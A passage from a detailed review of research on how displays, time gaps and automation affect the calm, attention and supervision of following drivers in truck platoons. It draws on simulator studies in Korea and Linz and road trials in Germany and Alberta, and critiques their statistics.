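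Peloton Technology's stated aim for the video was as much about how the driver felt as about safety. Luckevich, its director of production programmes, wrote in *V2V Communication in Platooning* that with the video the following driver "is able to feel more connected to the driving experience". The company's *Overview on Driver-Assistive Truck Platooning* (2019) reports no safety incidents and no hard braking with its first six customers. It does not compare drivers with and without the video, so this record does not show how much the video contributed.

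In *5G-MOBIX*, Kalem, Col and colleagues describe another version of the idea, which a European project tested at the Greek–Turkish border until June 2022. Trucks exchanged live video over 5G to make the following driver more aware of the road and less anxious. The engineers wanted a delay below 300 ms and measured about 70 ms between the devices on the trucks. They evaluated the network but not whether the drivers became more aware or less anxious. Cho and colleagues examined anxiety.

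### How the Korean team measured calm

The Korea Expressway Corporation's simulator has a truck cab on a moving platform. Each participant sat in the third truck of a platoon on a simulated 30 km stretch of the Seoul–Sejong Expressway, in light traffic. The truck steered itself and controlled its own speed.

Cho and colleagues required participants to have at least two years of truck-driving experience and a freight licence. Fifteen of the 20 participants had been driving for more than 20 years. But nine of the 20 did not work in the transport industry and only three drove for three hours or more a day, so the group was not typical of long-haul drivers.

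A sensor below the collarbone recorded breathing, and another, usually on the palm, recorded skin conductance. Cho and colleagues combined the two signals into what they call a stability index:

1. For each minute, they averaged the time between one breath and the next, and averaged the skin conductance.
2. They calculated the percentage change in each average from a baseline minute before the platooning began.
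3. They subtracted the change in conductance from the change in breathing interval.

stability index = percentage change in breathing interval − percentage change in skin conductance

Suppose a driver's breathing interval shortens from 4.0 to 3.6 s (−10 per cent) while skin conductance rises from 5 to 6 units (+20 per cent). The index is then −10 − 20 = −30. Slower breathing and drier palms raise the index, so a higher value should mean a calmer driver.

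The formula gives both signals equal weight, so a 20 per cent rise in conductance lowers the index as much as a 20 per cent shortening of the breathing interval, although the two changes may not reflect the same amount of anxiety. Cho and colleagues left out heart rate because it also changes with emotions such as happiness and sadness, but the same objection applies to skin conductance.

Drowsiness could also raise the index, which is a more serious problem for a driver who has to supervise. One of the two studies that Cho and colleagues cite for using bodily signals in this way is about detecting drowsy drivers from their breathing. This problem may not have mattered much in a session of about 20 minutes, but it would over a working day.

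Cho and colleagues recorded the baseline while participants were driving by hand and accelerating to 90 km/h, soon after they had started using the simulator. An index of zero therefore means that a driver was as calm as during the baseline, when they may not have been very calm because the simulator was still unfamiliar.

### Stability at five gaps

In the first part of the experiment, the system set the gap to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 s in random order and held each for two minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt at each gap on a nine-point scale, on which scores above 5 counted as anxious.

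| Time gap | Distance at 80 km/h | Stability index | Anxiety rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4.4 m | −4.6 | 7.10 |
| 0.4 s | 8.9 m | −2.2 | 6.57 |
| 0.6 s | 13.3 m | +1.8 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 s | 17.8 m | +1.5 | 4.57 |
| 1.0 s | 22.2 m | +1.9 | 4.30 |

Cho and colleagues print index values such as −0.0464 and −0.0215. Their formula yields percentages, so the printed values are probably fractions, and the table above therefore shows them multiplied by 100.

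The index rose by about 4 points between 0.4 and 0.6 s but by only 0.1 between 0.6 and 1.0 s. The anxiety ratings followed the same pattern. Cho and colleagues conclude that drivers become markedly less stable below 0.6 s and gain little from a longer gap, and they recommend 0.6 s.

The sensors and the ratings agree, so the drivers were probably uneasy at 0.2 and 0.4 s. This also fits the Tokyo results, in which stress rose as the gap shrank from 0.54 to 0.18 s. The exact threshold is less certain. It could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 s, because Cho and colleagues tested no gap in that range. They call the fall below 0.6 s significant but publish neither a test result nor the spread between drivers for the index. Two of the average ratings, 6.57 and 4.57, cannot come from 20 whole-number answers, so some answers may be missing.

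The distances are also inconsistent. Cho and colleagues give 0.6 s as 15 m, which is correct at 90 km/h, but the platoon ran at 80 km/h. If the simulator set the gap in metres, the drivers were following at 0.675 s rather than the recorded 0.6 s.

More importantly, the lead truck kept a steady speed in every run. In Tokyo, most of the stress came when the lead truck slowed down. Drivers may be calm enough at a gap of 0.6 s on an uneventful stretch of motorway but alarmed the first time the trailer's brake lights come on. The Californian drivers, who met real traffic, liked 0.6 s least of their five settings.

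### The gaps drivers chose with and without the display

The second part of the experiment tested the display, which Cho and colleagues call "see-through functionality". A screen in the cab showed live video of the road ahead of the platoon. The gap started at 0.6 s, and participants adjusted it in 0.1 s steps, between 0.2 and 1.0 s, until it suited them. They did this once with the display and once without it, and the two trials together took about four minutes.

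| Gap chosen | Drivers without the display | Drivers with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 s | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 s | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 s | 3 | 1 |
| 1.0 s, the longest allowed | 13 | 11 |
| Average | 0.915 s | 0.865 s |

The column headings in the published version of this table run from 0.2 to 1.0 s in steps of 0.2 s, which must be a mistake. With those headings, the average without the display would be 0.83 s. The table here uses headings from 0.6 to 1.0 s in steps of 0.1 s because they reproduce both published averages and both standard deviations.

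The averages differ by 0.05 s, or 1.1 m at 80 km/h. Cho and colleagues found this difference significant (p = 0.023) using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each driver's two choices. Six drivers chose a shorter gap with the display, 14 chose the same gap, and none chose a longer one.

From the counts, and because nobody lengthened the gap with the display, the 14 drivers who made the same choice twice must be the three at 0.6 s and the 11 who stayed at 1.0 s. The three had settled on the gap at which the trial began and may have seen no reason to adjust it, while the 11 had reached the limit. All four drivers who had chosen 0.8 or 0.9 s without the display shortened the gap when they had it, as did two of the 13 at the limit. These six shortened it by an average of 0.17 s, or 3.7 m.

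The display may therefore have had a larger effect than the overall average suggests. If a driver wanted 1.5 s without the display and 1.2 s with it, the simulator would have recorded 1.0 s both times. The limit could equally have hidden that some drivers wanted a longer gap with the display, perhaps because they found it distracting. The Californian drivers' favourite gap, 1.2 s, was not available in the Korean test.

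The statistical result is fragile because so few drivers changed their choice. When only six change and all six move in the same direction, an exact version of the test gives p = 0.03, the lowest value possible with six changes. If one of them had moved the other way, p would have been above 0.06.

The order of the trials could also explain some of the change. Cho and colleagues randomised the order of the five gaps in the first part, but they do not report alternating which display condition came first. If most participants chose without the display first, they may have accepted a shorter gap the second time because they were used to the truck ahead. Participants also knew how the experiment worked and may have guessed that the new screen was supposed to make them more comfortable.

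### Whether the display made drivers calmer

Cho and colleagues conclude from the gaps drivers chose that the display "enhances psychological stability, even under a short time gap". They do not report the stability index or the anxiety ratings with and without the display, although the drivers wore the sensors throughout.

Choosing a shorter gap is indirect evidence that a driver is calm. A driver might come closer because the video is reassuring, because it makes the drive more interesting, or just to see what happens. In California, one driver spent most of his time at the gap he later ranked last.

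The first part of the experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the chosen gaps measure stability. The index was almost the same at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 s, so if it measured what mattered to the drivers, they should have had little reason to prefer one of these gaps to another. Yet without the display, 17 of the 20 chose a gap longer than 0.6 s, and 13 chose the longest gap allowed. They evidently wanted something from the extra distance that the index did not measure, perhaps time to react or a better view past the trailer.

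The phrase "even under a short time gap" overstates the evidence. With the display, no driver chose a gap below 0.6 s, and the drivers who responded to it ended up at 0.7 to 0.9 s, where the index had already shown no problem. The results therefore do not show that the display would have calmed drivers at 0.2 or 0.4 s, the gaps at which they were anxious.

A more direct test would record the same signals at a fixed gap of 0.4 s, with the display on and off. It would also help show whether the short gap or the blocked view caused the stress in Tokyo.

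### Calmer drivers and better supervisors

Even if the display calms drivers, that would not make them better supervisors. A supervisor has to notice trouble, understand it and act in time. The Korean drivers faced no emergency, and Cho and colleagues did not measure where the drivers looked. The Dutch team had at least tracked drivers' eyes and staged a takeover in their study, *The effect of see-through truck on driver monitoring patterns*.

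Reassurance could also make a supervisor less safe. A driver who shortens the gap from 1.0 to 0.8 s because the road on the screen looks clear has 0.2 s less to respond if the automation fails. The display might make up for this by giving earlier warning, but only if the driver is watching it at the right moment. All the gaps available in the Korean test were already shorter than the roughly 1.5 s that ENSEMBLE adopted for a driver who remains responsible.

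Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display*, tested whether seeing past the vehicle in front helps people brake. Forty car drivers, half of them novices, drove by hand in a simulator behind a line of two cars. The foremost car braked six times in each drive. In separate drives, participants had no extra information or one of four displays low on the windscreen. One display showed live video from the car directly in front. The other three used simple graphics to show when the foremost car braked, and two also showed the distance or time gap between the two cars ahead.

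Drivers braked 0.65 s sooner with the plain brake icon than with no display, and 0.66 s sooner with the time-gap graphic. They also braked 0.34 s sooner with the time-gap graphic than with the video. These estimates imply that drivers braked about 0.3 s sooner with the video than with no display, but Gu and colleagues do not list that difference as significant. They conclude that the video demanded more attention "without observable benefits", and that drivers were safest with the brake icon.

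This is probably because a driver has to look at video and interpret it, whereas an icon that turns red needs little interpretation. The delay in a real video link would add to the disadvantage. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Followers' Car-Following Behaviors using Rear-Facing eHMIs* that drivers on the road braked more quickly overall when a screen on the back of the car in front showed such information. Live video was one of the four versions.

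These drivers were steering and braking themselves, so the video competed with driving for their attention. A driver supervising an automated truck has more attention to spare, and a trailer hides much more of the road than a car does. The simulator test also favoured the icon, because the only hazard was a vehicle that could transmit its own braking. A tyre lying in the road or a closed lane transmits nothing, so a driver behind a trailer would need a picture or a lead driver's warning to know about it.

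## Displays of platoon status instead of video: the 2026 Linz experiment

A status display is simpler than live video and can show the following driver whether the automation is still working. It needs no camera or video link because the vehicles in a platoon already measure or exchange the necessary data. The Californian truck drivers had one and found it useful. At Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, Hager and colleagues tested whether a status display makes people better supervisors. With the display, drivers interfered less with the automation. They also crashed more often, although the display may not have been the reason.

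### A display of connection and distance

The Linz display showed the word "connected" or "disconnected", a link symbol and the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres. The word and symbol turned green when the platoon was connected. The system also sounded an alarm if the distance fell below a set threshold.

The 50 participants, 30 men and 20 women with an average age of 33, needed an ordinary driving licence but no experience with trucks. They sat in a simulator on a moving platform and practised for about five minutes without any critical braking.

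Each participant then completed six trials on a straight motorway. The lead vehicle accelerated to 80 km/h, and the following vehicle was set to follow 10 m behind automatically, a time gap of 0.45 s. At an unpredictable point, the lead vehicle braked at 2, 4 or 6 m/s². The simulator cut the platoon link at the same moment, so the participant had to brake. Each participant experienced all three braking strengths both with the display on and with it off.

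Participants could use the pedals and steering wheel whenever they thought it necessary. Hager and colleagues counted only the interventions made before the lead vehicle braked, while the automation was still working.

| Lead vehicle's braking | Interventions per trial, with display | Interventions per trial, without | Collisions with display | Collisions without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.18 | 1.90 | 19 of 49 (39%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
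| 4 m/s² | 1.13 | 1.73 | 21 of 47 (45%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| 6 m/s² | 1.06 | 1.74 | 16 of 49 (33%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| All trials | about 1.1 | about 1.8 | 56 of 145 (39%) | 32 of 148 (22%) |

Drivers intervened 80 per cent more often without the display (rate ratio 1.80, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.45). This estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the order of the trials and lets the display affect each person differently. The simple averages in the table differ by about 60 per cent. The difference is large by either measure and appeared at all three braking strengths.

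The display had no significant effect on how soon drivers braked after the lead vehicle did. They took an estimated 14 per cent longer without it, but the interval runs from 17 per cent less time to 56 per cent more (p = 0.43). The experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter at a short gap.

The alarm may have come too late to help. Hager and colleagues do not give its threshold, but it must have been below 10 m, or the alarm would have sounded throughout normal platooning. If the threshold was 7 m and the lead vehicle braked at 6 m/s² while the following vehicle held its speed, the alarm would have sounded after 1.0 s, when the gap had shrunk from 10 to 7 m, and the vehicles would have collided 0.8 s later. An alarm triggered by the loss of the link would have sounded one second earlier.

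### Why the collision difference was not significant

Collisions occurred in 56 of the 145 trials with the display (odds of 0.63) and in 32 of the 148 trials without it (odds of 0.28). The odds ratio for trials without the display, relative to those with it, is 0.44. If the 293 trials had been independent, this would be strong evidence against the display, with a standard test giving a p-value of about 0.002.

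Each person contributed up to six trials, so the trials were not independent. Hager and colleagues used a model that accounted for this and for trial order. The model gave an odds ratio of 0.605, with a confidence interval from 0.327 to 1.120. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not significant (p = 0.11).

Trial order had a clear effect of its own on collisions (p = 0.002). The researchers describe it as "structurally linked" to the display condition, so the trials with the display were not spread evenly over the session. If more of them came early, participants would have had less practice at stopping the simulated vehicle in those trials, which would have caused some of the extra collisions. The change in the odds ratio from 0.44 to 0.605 fits that explanation.

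The model can separate the effect of practice from that of the display only by assuming that each additional trial changes the odds of a collision by the same factor, but people often improve most in their first few attempts. Switching the display on or off partway through may also have disrupted what participants had learned, as Hager and colleagues acknowledge. Starting half the participants with the display and half without it would have largely solved the problem.

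The experiment therefore does not establish that the display caused collisions, but it does not show that the display was safe either. With the display, the odds of a collision were an estimated 1.65 times as high, with a confidence interval from 11 per cent lower to about three times as high.

### The puzzle of the 2-second gap

The response times are harder to interpret than the collisions. Hager and colleagues write that they limited this analysis to trials with a time gap of at least 2 s when the lead vehicle braked, to keep only safety-critical events. But a longer gap makes braking less critical, and 2 s at 80 km/h is 44 m, more than four times the set gap. They may have meant at most 2 s.

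Yet many drivers may really have dropped back. A driver who is 10 m behind a vehicle braking at 6 m/s², and who can brake at 7 m/s², must start braking within about 0.7 s to avoid a collision. If the lead vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver has about 2.7 s. Hard braking should therefore have caused far more collisions than gentle braking, but it caused the fewest, and drivers avoided a collision in three quarters of the hard-braking trials. That would be surprising if they had all been 10 m behind, unless the lead vehicle braked only briefly.

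The response-time statistics also imply that the analysis included at least about 140 of the 293 trials. If the 2 s rule was applied as written, drivers had more than quadrupled the gap in nearly half the trials or more.

The finding on response times would then apply only to drivers who had already stopped following closely, and would leave out those with the least time to react. It would also compare unlike groups, because the display made people intervene less and so probably affected who had dropped back. The drivers who had the display and remained in the analysis might have been unusually cautious. If the rule was really a maximum of 2 s, the finding is more relevant to platooning.

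### Whether fewer interventions mean better supervision

Hager and colleagues think the drop in interventions shows that supervision improved and the platoon became more stable. When a driver brakes for no reason, the vehicles behind have to brake too, and the platoon loses some of its fuel saving. A driver who can see that the link is working and the distance is steady at 10 m has less reason to brake unnecessarily. The researchers tested only two vehicles, so the benefit to a longer platoon is an inference.

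But in this experiment, intervening was often sensible. In every trial the automation stopped helping at the moment the lead vehicle braked. Until then the display showed a green "connected" label, which was accurate but gave no sign that the link was about to fail. A nervous driver who had already dropped back had more time to respond than one who relied on the label and stayed 10 m behind.

This could also explain the collisions. If people left the gap alone because of the display, they would have been closer when the lead vehicle braked, and more of them would have hit it even if they reacted just as fast. The simulator recorded the gap throughout, so comparing the gaps at the moment of braking would test this. Distraction is another possibility, since the screen was to the driver's right and drivers may have looked away from the vehicle ahead to read the number on it.

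A count of interventions cannot distinguish better judgement from greater reluctance to act. That would take trials in which the automation sometimes works and sometimes develops a fault that a driver could notice, such as a slowly shrinking gap. The d′ measure from the red-car experiment could then be used to score drivers on how well they tell the two apart. These invented figures show how it would work:

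| | Intervenes when the automation works | Intervenes when it is failing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Display that improves judgement | 30% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Display that only reassures | 30% | 68% | 1.0 |

Both invented displays halve the number of unnecessary interventions. The reassuring one makes the driver less willing to intervene at all, so the driver misses far more failures. The Linz experiment measured only unnecessary interventions (the first column), because its one failure came without warning.

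Signs of calm have the same weakness. A lower heart rate, drier palms, a shorter chosen gap and a foot kept off the brake can mean either that a driver has correctly judged the automation to be reliable or that the driver trusts it too much. The Korean drivers who shortened their gaps never faced a failure that would have shown whether their confidence was justified. The three drivers who hit pedestrians in Munich had trusted the system to tell them when to act.

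Hager and colleagues suggest measuring drivers' state in future experiments to explain why the display affected some people more than others. Such measurements could show which drivers were calm, but to find out whether their calm was justified, the researchers would need to compare each driver's trust with how often the automation fails and with what the driver does when it fails.

### The German displays of 2016

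An earlier study had a more encouraging result. In *Supporting Truck Platooning* (2016), Friedrichs, Ostendorp and Lüdtke of the German institute OFFIS tested two visual displays in a driving simulator. Their work was part of COMPANION, a European project that developed ways for trucks to form platoons during a journey. According to Hager and colleagues, the displays increased drivers' trust, helped them anticipate hazards and reduced crashes.

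If drivers trust a system more and also crash less, their trust has at least not made them careless. That combination is better evidence of good supervision than fewer interventions alone. In Linz, drivers behaved as if they trusted the automation more, but there was no sign of a safety benefit.

Hager and colleagues point out that the German simulator had no realistic motion and no sound, so a collision may have felt less urgent than it would in a moving cab. This is a fair reason to doubt how closely the crash rates would match those on the road. But a lack of motion affects drivers with and without a display, so it does not explain why a display would reduce crashes.

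The content of the displays may matter more. The Linz screen showed the platoon's present state but not what the lead vehicle was likely to do next. In Endsley's terms, it supported perception of the situation but did little for projection, so a driver could know that the gap was exactly 10 m and still be surprised when the lead vehicle braked. The German displays reportedly helped drivers to anticipate, which would give them time to prepare.

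The same group also used a questionnaire to ask truck drivers what they needed. In *Design of a Human-Machine Interface for Truck Platooning*, Sadeghian Borojeni, Friedrichs and colleagues (2016) worked out which information drivers need in each phase of platooning, since they must stay aware of the situation while seeing very little of the road and handling a lot of information. The Linz display, with its status label and distance, closely matched what the drivers had asked for.

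*PlatoonPal* (2016), by Friedrichs, Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues, describes a subsequent road test in which drivers used an assistance system in three platooning trucks. The researchers had designed it with drivers who reportedly feared following closely and mistrusted the automation. Drivers liked the system and preferred information closely related to their current situation. Their approval matters because drivers may ignore or switch off a display they dislike. But it doesn't show that the display makes them safer, since they may like it because it reassures them.

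### Telling drivers about traffic beyond the vehicle ahead

A display can also help drivers anticipate by showing what traffic further ahead is doing, even without video. The most detailed test of this is the simulator experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which car drivers braked sooner with a simple brake icon than with no display. Participants drove by hand, so the experiment measured the value of the information separately from trust in automation.

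The 40 drivers followed two cars on a suburban road with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The foremost car slowed to 11 km/h from either 29 or 58 km/h, braking at 1.3, 5 or 9.6 m/s², and the car directly in front of the participant reacted as a typical driver would. Each person drove five times, for a total of 1,200 braking events. Unlike the Linz team, Gu and colleagues systematically varied the order of the displays between participants, so practice should have affected the results for each display about equally.

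The next table compares each display with no display. The gaps and times to collision are the smallest values during the braking events. A dash means the difference was not significant.

| Display | Start of braking | Smallest time gap | Smallest time to collision | Share of normal driving spent looking at the display area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake icon | 0.65 s sooner | +0.75 s | +3.1 s | – |
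| Distance between the two cars ahead | – | – | +2.5 s | +3 points |
| Time gap between the two cars ahead | 0.66 s sooner | +0.50 s | +2.2 s | +4 points |
| Live video | – | – | – | +10 points |

The brake icon gave the largest safety margins and drew the least attention. Drivers did not look noticeably more at its spot on the windscreen than when that spot was empty. The live video drew the most attention, and drivers using it spent 9 percentage points less of their time looking at the road ahead than with no display.

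The distance graphic, by contrast, left drivers further from a collision but did not make them brake significantly sooner, so measuring response time alone would not have shown its benefit. Gu and colleagues suggest that drivers used the graphic to judge how urgent the situation was and braked when they needed to, instead of reacting to every brake signal.

None of the displays changed drivers' average following gap between braking events. This is some evidence against the worry that better information leads people to follow more closely, at least among drivers who control the gap themselves. The displays also worked about equally well for novices and experienced drivers, even though novices followed 1.2 s closer on average. However, the drives did not last the weeks or months over which habits might change.

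A smaller experiment by the same research group helps explain why the video did so poorly. In *HMI Design for Chain-Braking Event Based on V2V Communication* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 12 people watched simulated traffic on a computer screen and pressed the space bar when they thought they should brake. They responded 0.5 s sooner with either a warning sign or live video than with no display. A warning signal on the video's border lit up when the foremost car braked, so participants did not have to spot the braking in the picture. The later video had no such signal, and the advantage over no display was no longer significant.

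The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison only tentatively suggests a design that a platoon could use, which would combine a picture for detail with a clear signal when something needs attention. Even so, participants rated the video 15 points lower for usability than no display, on a scale of 0 to 100. Seven of the 12 complained that it distracted them or sometimes blocked their view. Yet participants said they understood the movement of the vehicles ahead slightly better with the video than with the sign.

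For a following truck, the useful signal would be about traffic ahead of the lead truck. Those vehicles would not need radios, because the lead truck could detect one slowing with its sensors and send a warning back through the platoon. At 80 km/h, a truck travels 14 m in the time that drivers gained from the brake icon, which is slightly more than the length of a 0.6 s gap. A supervisor might gain less time, because they have to decide whether the automation will handle the problem before they act.

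Gu and colleagues also warn that drivers may brake whenever the icon lights up, even if the foremost car is far away and no action is needed. In a platoon, this would waste fuel and, as ENSEMBLE's safety analysis found, endanger any car close behind. An icon that appeared only when the lead truck was likely to have to brake would reduce this risk, but it would have to account for distance and speed as well as brake lights.

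## Road trials with professional drivers in Germany and Canada

Any display in a following truck draws the driver's eyes away from other things. The best evidence of how professional drivers use such a display in a real platoon comes from a German trial in 2018. The drivers looked at the display less than 5 per cent of the time while the platoon ran steadily, but about 40 per cent when the trucks had to uncouple. A Canadian trial in 2022 produced weaker data, but its drivers described in detail how an unreliable system made their work harder.

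### Two-hour drives on the A9 motorway

The German trial, called EDDI, used two MAN trucks on the A9 between Munich and Nuremberg. The following truck steered, accelerated and braked by itself 15 m behind the lead truck, a time gap of 0.68 s at 80 km/h. Its driver had to supervise this Level 2 system with hands on the wheel. *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) reports where the drivers looked and how sleepy they felt.

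Ten drivers from a haulage company, with an average of 14 years in the job, took part. In May and June 2018 they drove the route in ordinary trucks during normal deliveries, which provided 20 manual drives for comparison. They then had 50 hours of training: ten on general driving safety, ten on theory, ten on a test track and 20 on the motorway.

For the platoon drives, two drivers left Munich at about 6 p.m., rested for half an hour in Nuremberg and swapped trucks for the return. Each direction took about two hours and covered 145 km, of which 82 km were planned for platooning. The team completed 33 of 40 planned drives, so the trucks platooned for about 34 hours at most.

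The drivers never supervised for long without interruption, because traffic, technical problems and legal requirements split a typical drive into six periods of platooning. Even if the trucks had platooned for the full 82 km, each period would have averaged only 14 km, or about ten minutes.

### Where drivers looked

The drivers wore glasses that tracked their gaze. To study steady driving, Castritius and colleagues took one five-minute interval without interruptions or sudden events from the middle of each drive. To study coupling and uncoupling, they took the first 30 s of each.

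| Situation | Looking at the road ahead | Looking at the display |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | about 90% | 5.7% |
| Steady platooning, lead driver | about 75% | 15.0% |
| Steady platooning, following driver | about 90% | 4.6% |
| Coupling, following driver | 70.3% | 26.9% |
| Uncoupling, following driver | 55.4% | 42.2% |

During steady platooning, following drivers looked ahead as much as when driving manually. Castritius and colleagues conclude that automation did not reduce their situation awareness. But the "road ahead" in their analysis included the back of the trailer, as it did in the Dutch see-through experiment, and a driver 15 m behind a trailer can look forward 90 per cent of the time and still learn little about the traffic in front of the lead truck. The figures come from only six drivers because the recordings of the other four were incomplete.

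Lead drivers looked at the road significantly less than when driving manually (p = 0.028). They seem to have used the display to keep track of the truck behind, which was so close that they could see only a small part of it in the mirror. The drivers differed greatly, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of time they spent looking at the display runs from below zero to 31 per cent. Castritius and colleagues point out that car drivers in an earlier simulator study also looked at the centre of the road 75 per cent of the time when driving manually.

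Even so, it is a concern that the only person in the platoon with a clear view of the road spent part of the time checking on the truck behind.

### When the trucks had to uncouple

The platoon uncoupled at the end of the route, when a car cut in, or when something went wrong. A light strip on the following driver's steering wheel turned red to request a takeover, and the display showed the distance to the lead truck in metres. It also showed an error message if the uncoupling was unexpected.

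Castritius and colleagues recorded 495 couplings and uncouplings and could analyse 166. Following drivers looked at the display significantly more when uncoupling than when coupling (p = 0.014). In the first two seconds after uncoupling began, they were looking at it in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. The share then settled at about 40 per cent for much of the next 20 s. Lead drivers followed a similar pattern, although uncoupling required no action from them.

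Castritius and colleagues warn that the platoon "goes blindfolded" if both drivers look at their displays at the same time. They do not report how often this happened, but it can be estimated from the percentages. If the two drivers' glances were independent, both would have been looking at a display for about 36 to 64 per cent of the first two seconds and about 16 per cent of the time after that. The true figures could be higher because the same event prompted both drivers to look.

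Some of the looking at the display was useful, because a following driver needs to know whether the truck is still braking automatically. However, the driver was also taking back control 15 m behind a trailer, sometimes just after a car had cut in between. At 80 km/h, the truck travels 22 m during a one-second glance at the display, which is more than the gap. Vibration in the cab made the eye tracking too imprecise to measure individual glances, so the average share of 40 per cent could represent many short glances or a few dangerously long ones.

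### Adding another screen

These results suggest that a forward-view display would suit steady platooning better than uncoupling. During steady platooning, the existing display took up little of the following driver's time, and a view of the road would give the driver more information than the view of the trailer ahead. During uncoupling, live video would compete with the status messages for the driver's attention while the driver was resuming steering and braking. As soon as the system requests a takeover, it could switch off the video or replace it with a simple warning.

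Castritius and colleagues propose a head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen so drivers can read it without looking down. They also suggest replacing the constantly changing number of metres with a graphic scale. For lead drivers, they suggest either a head-up display or an extended mirror to make it easier to check on the truck behind.

The road trials did not test a head-up display, and moving information to the windscreen does not reduce how much a driver has to read. In the simulator experiment by Gu and colleagues, the displays were already low on the windscreen, yet live video reduced the time drivers spent looking at the road. A head-up display may work better in a following truck, where it would cover part of the trailer instead of open road and keep the driver's eyes close to the trailer's brake lights. In the lead truck, it could obscure or distract from the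 traffic that both drivers need to know about.

Part of the message could also reach the driver without a screen. In Zhang's pooled analysis, people took over much faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. A spoken message such as "car ahead, take over" could tell the driver what had happened without their having to read text.

### Why the drivers did not report more sleepiness

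The drivers rated their sleepiness before and after each drive on the nine-point Karolinska scale. Ratings rose during the drives (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference between manual driving, leading and following (p = 0.28). The highest value for any driver, after manual driving, was 5.5, which is close to "neither alert nor sleepy".

Drivers could also report the moment in a drive when they had felt least alert. Ratings for these moments averaged 5.8 in manual driving, 4.1 in the following truck and 3.9 in the lead truck. The drivers rated their chance of falling asleep in the following truck as medium before the trial and low afterwards.

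This is more encouraging than the Swedish simulator results, in which automation made drivers sleepier within 45 minutes. But several features of the German trial would have helped drivers stay awake. Castritius and colleagues acknowledge that each platooning period was short and that the researchers who rode along to run the equipment may have made drivers more determined to stay alert. The manual drives also always came first and were part of an ordinary working day, while the platoon drives were a novelty.

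The timing of the ratings may also have hidden some sleepiness. Only 82 of the 145 km were meant for platooning, so drivers presumably drove from the motorway to the depot by hand, which could have woken them up before they gave their final rating.

The drivers did not think the result would hold for a full shift. One said that eight or nine hours would "definitely be different". Another said that he had deliberately stayed focused in the following truck because the system was not yet mature. His comment suggests that drivers may stay alert partly because they do not trust the automation, and may become less alert as it improves.

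### How experience changed drivers' opinions

The same ten drivers completed questionnaires and interviews before their training and again in December 2018, after the test drives and up to three weeks of commercial runs. Castritius, Hecht and colleagues (2020) scored their answers from −2 (fully disagree) to 2 (fully agree) in *Acceptance of truck platooning by professional drivers on German highways*.

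| What the drivers rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platooning is easy to use | −0.15 | 1.30 |
| It is safe | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| It is useful to me | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| It is useful to companies, traffic and the environment | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| It improves a driver's standing at work | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| The 15 m gap scares me | 0.70 | −1.40 |

Drivers' fear of the short gap changed most. Before the trial, they dreaded the "white wall" of the trailer in front, and one predicted that the following driver would be "about to explode". Afterwards, he called platooning "quite relaxed". Another driver said the gap felt awkward at first but soon became normal.

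The drivers attributed much of their trust to the training, especially a demonstration of full braking on the test track. This may help explain why they were calmer than the men in the Tokyo simulator, who were new to automated truck driving.

Drivers reported 15 critical situations, most of them caused by cars cutting in. They rated the cut-ins 4.5 out of 10 on average, meaning unpleasant but not dangerous. The cars entered directly in front of the drivers, who could see what was happening and so could brake if necessary. The drivers also mentioned the danger of broken-down vehicles on the hard shoulder, which the trailer ahead can hide until very late.

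Seven of the ten drivers said that they would use the system, two were undecided and one would not. But they expected to like following in a future supervised platoon less than driving without one, rating them 0.8 and 1.1 on a scale from −3 to 3. They saw more benefit in a system that did not need constant supervision.

The results may also be too favourable, because the drivers were volunteers from one company and knew each other. No comparison group had the training without the platoon drives. Greater trust also does not show that the drivers had become better supervisors. One driver said he would trust the system at a gap of only 5 m, where he could not brake in time if the automation failed.

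Drivers were less enthusiastic in a Dutch road trial. TNO (2023) found that their satisfaction was slightly positive in the lead truck but neutral in the following truck. The radio-based controller made the following truck's speed fluctuate, and there were some signs that drivers trusted the controller slightly less than ordinary adaptive cruise control. Drivers may come to accept a short gap after practice, but only if the truck behaves smoothly and predictably.

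### The shortened trial in Alberta

The Canadian trial was meant to study passive fatigue. Its partners included the University of Alberta, the haulier Bison Transport and the automation company Pronto. They planned for 20 drivers to spend six months driving alone, leading and following at different gaps. Early road tests revealed so many problems that the partners cut data collection to three weeks in January 2022, and only nine drivers took part.

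The results are in the Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial Driver Experience Assessment* (September 2022). Drivers in the early tests had been concerned about how little training they had received, so a trainer rode in every cab, which would have made monotony and fatigue less likely. The supplier of the heart-rate shirts went bankrupt, and replacement devices arrived too late. The researchers state that their data support no conclusion about how automation or platooning affects drivers.

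The trucks drove on Highway 2 between Calgary and Edmonton, mostly carrying retail goods. They could platoon on a 234 km stretch, with Level 2 automation steering both trucks and controlling their speed. Drivers used gap settings of 3, 4 and 5 s, but the actual gaps at the 3 and 5 s settings were about 4 and 6 s, or 106 and 158 m at the usual speed of 95 km/h.

Vehicle data in the Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial Final On-Road Trial Report* (2022) show that the platoon disengaged an average of 60 times per trip at the 3 s setting and 81 times at 5 s. The 28 platooning trips averaged 74 minutes in platoon mode, so the platoon disengaged roughly once a minute. Interview notes describe platooning on this route as apparently stable, so some disengagements may have been too brief for the drivers to notice.

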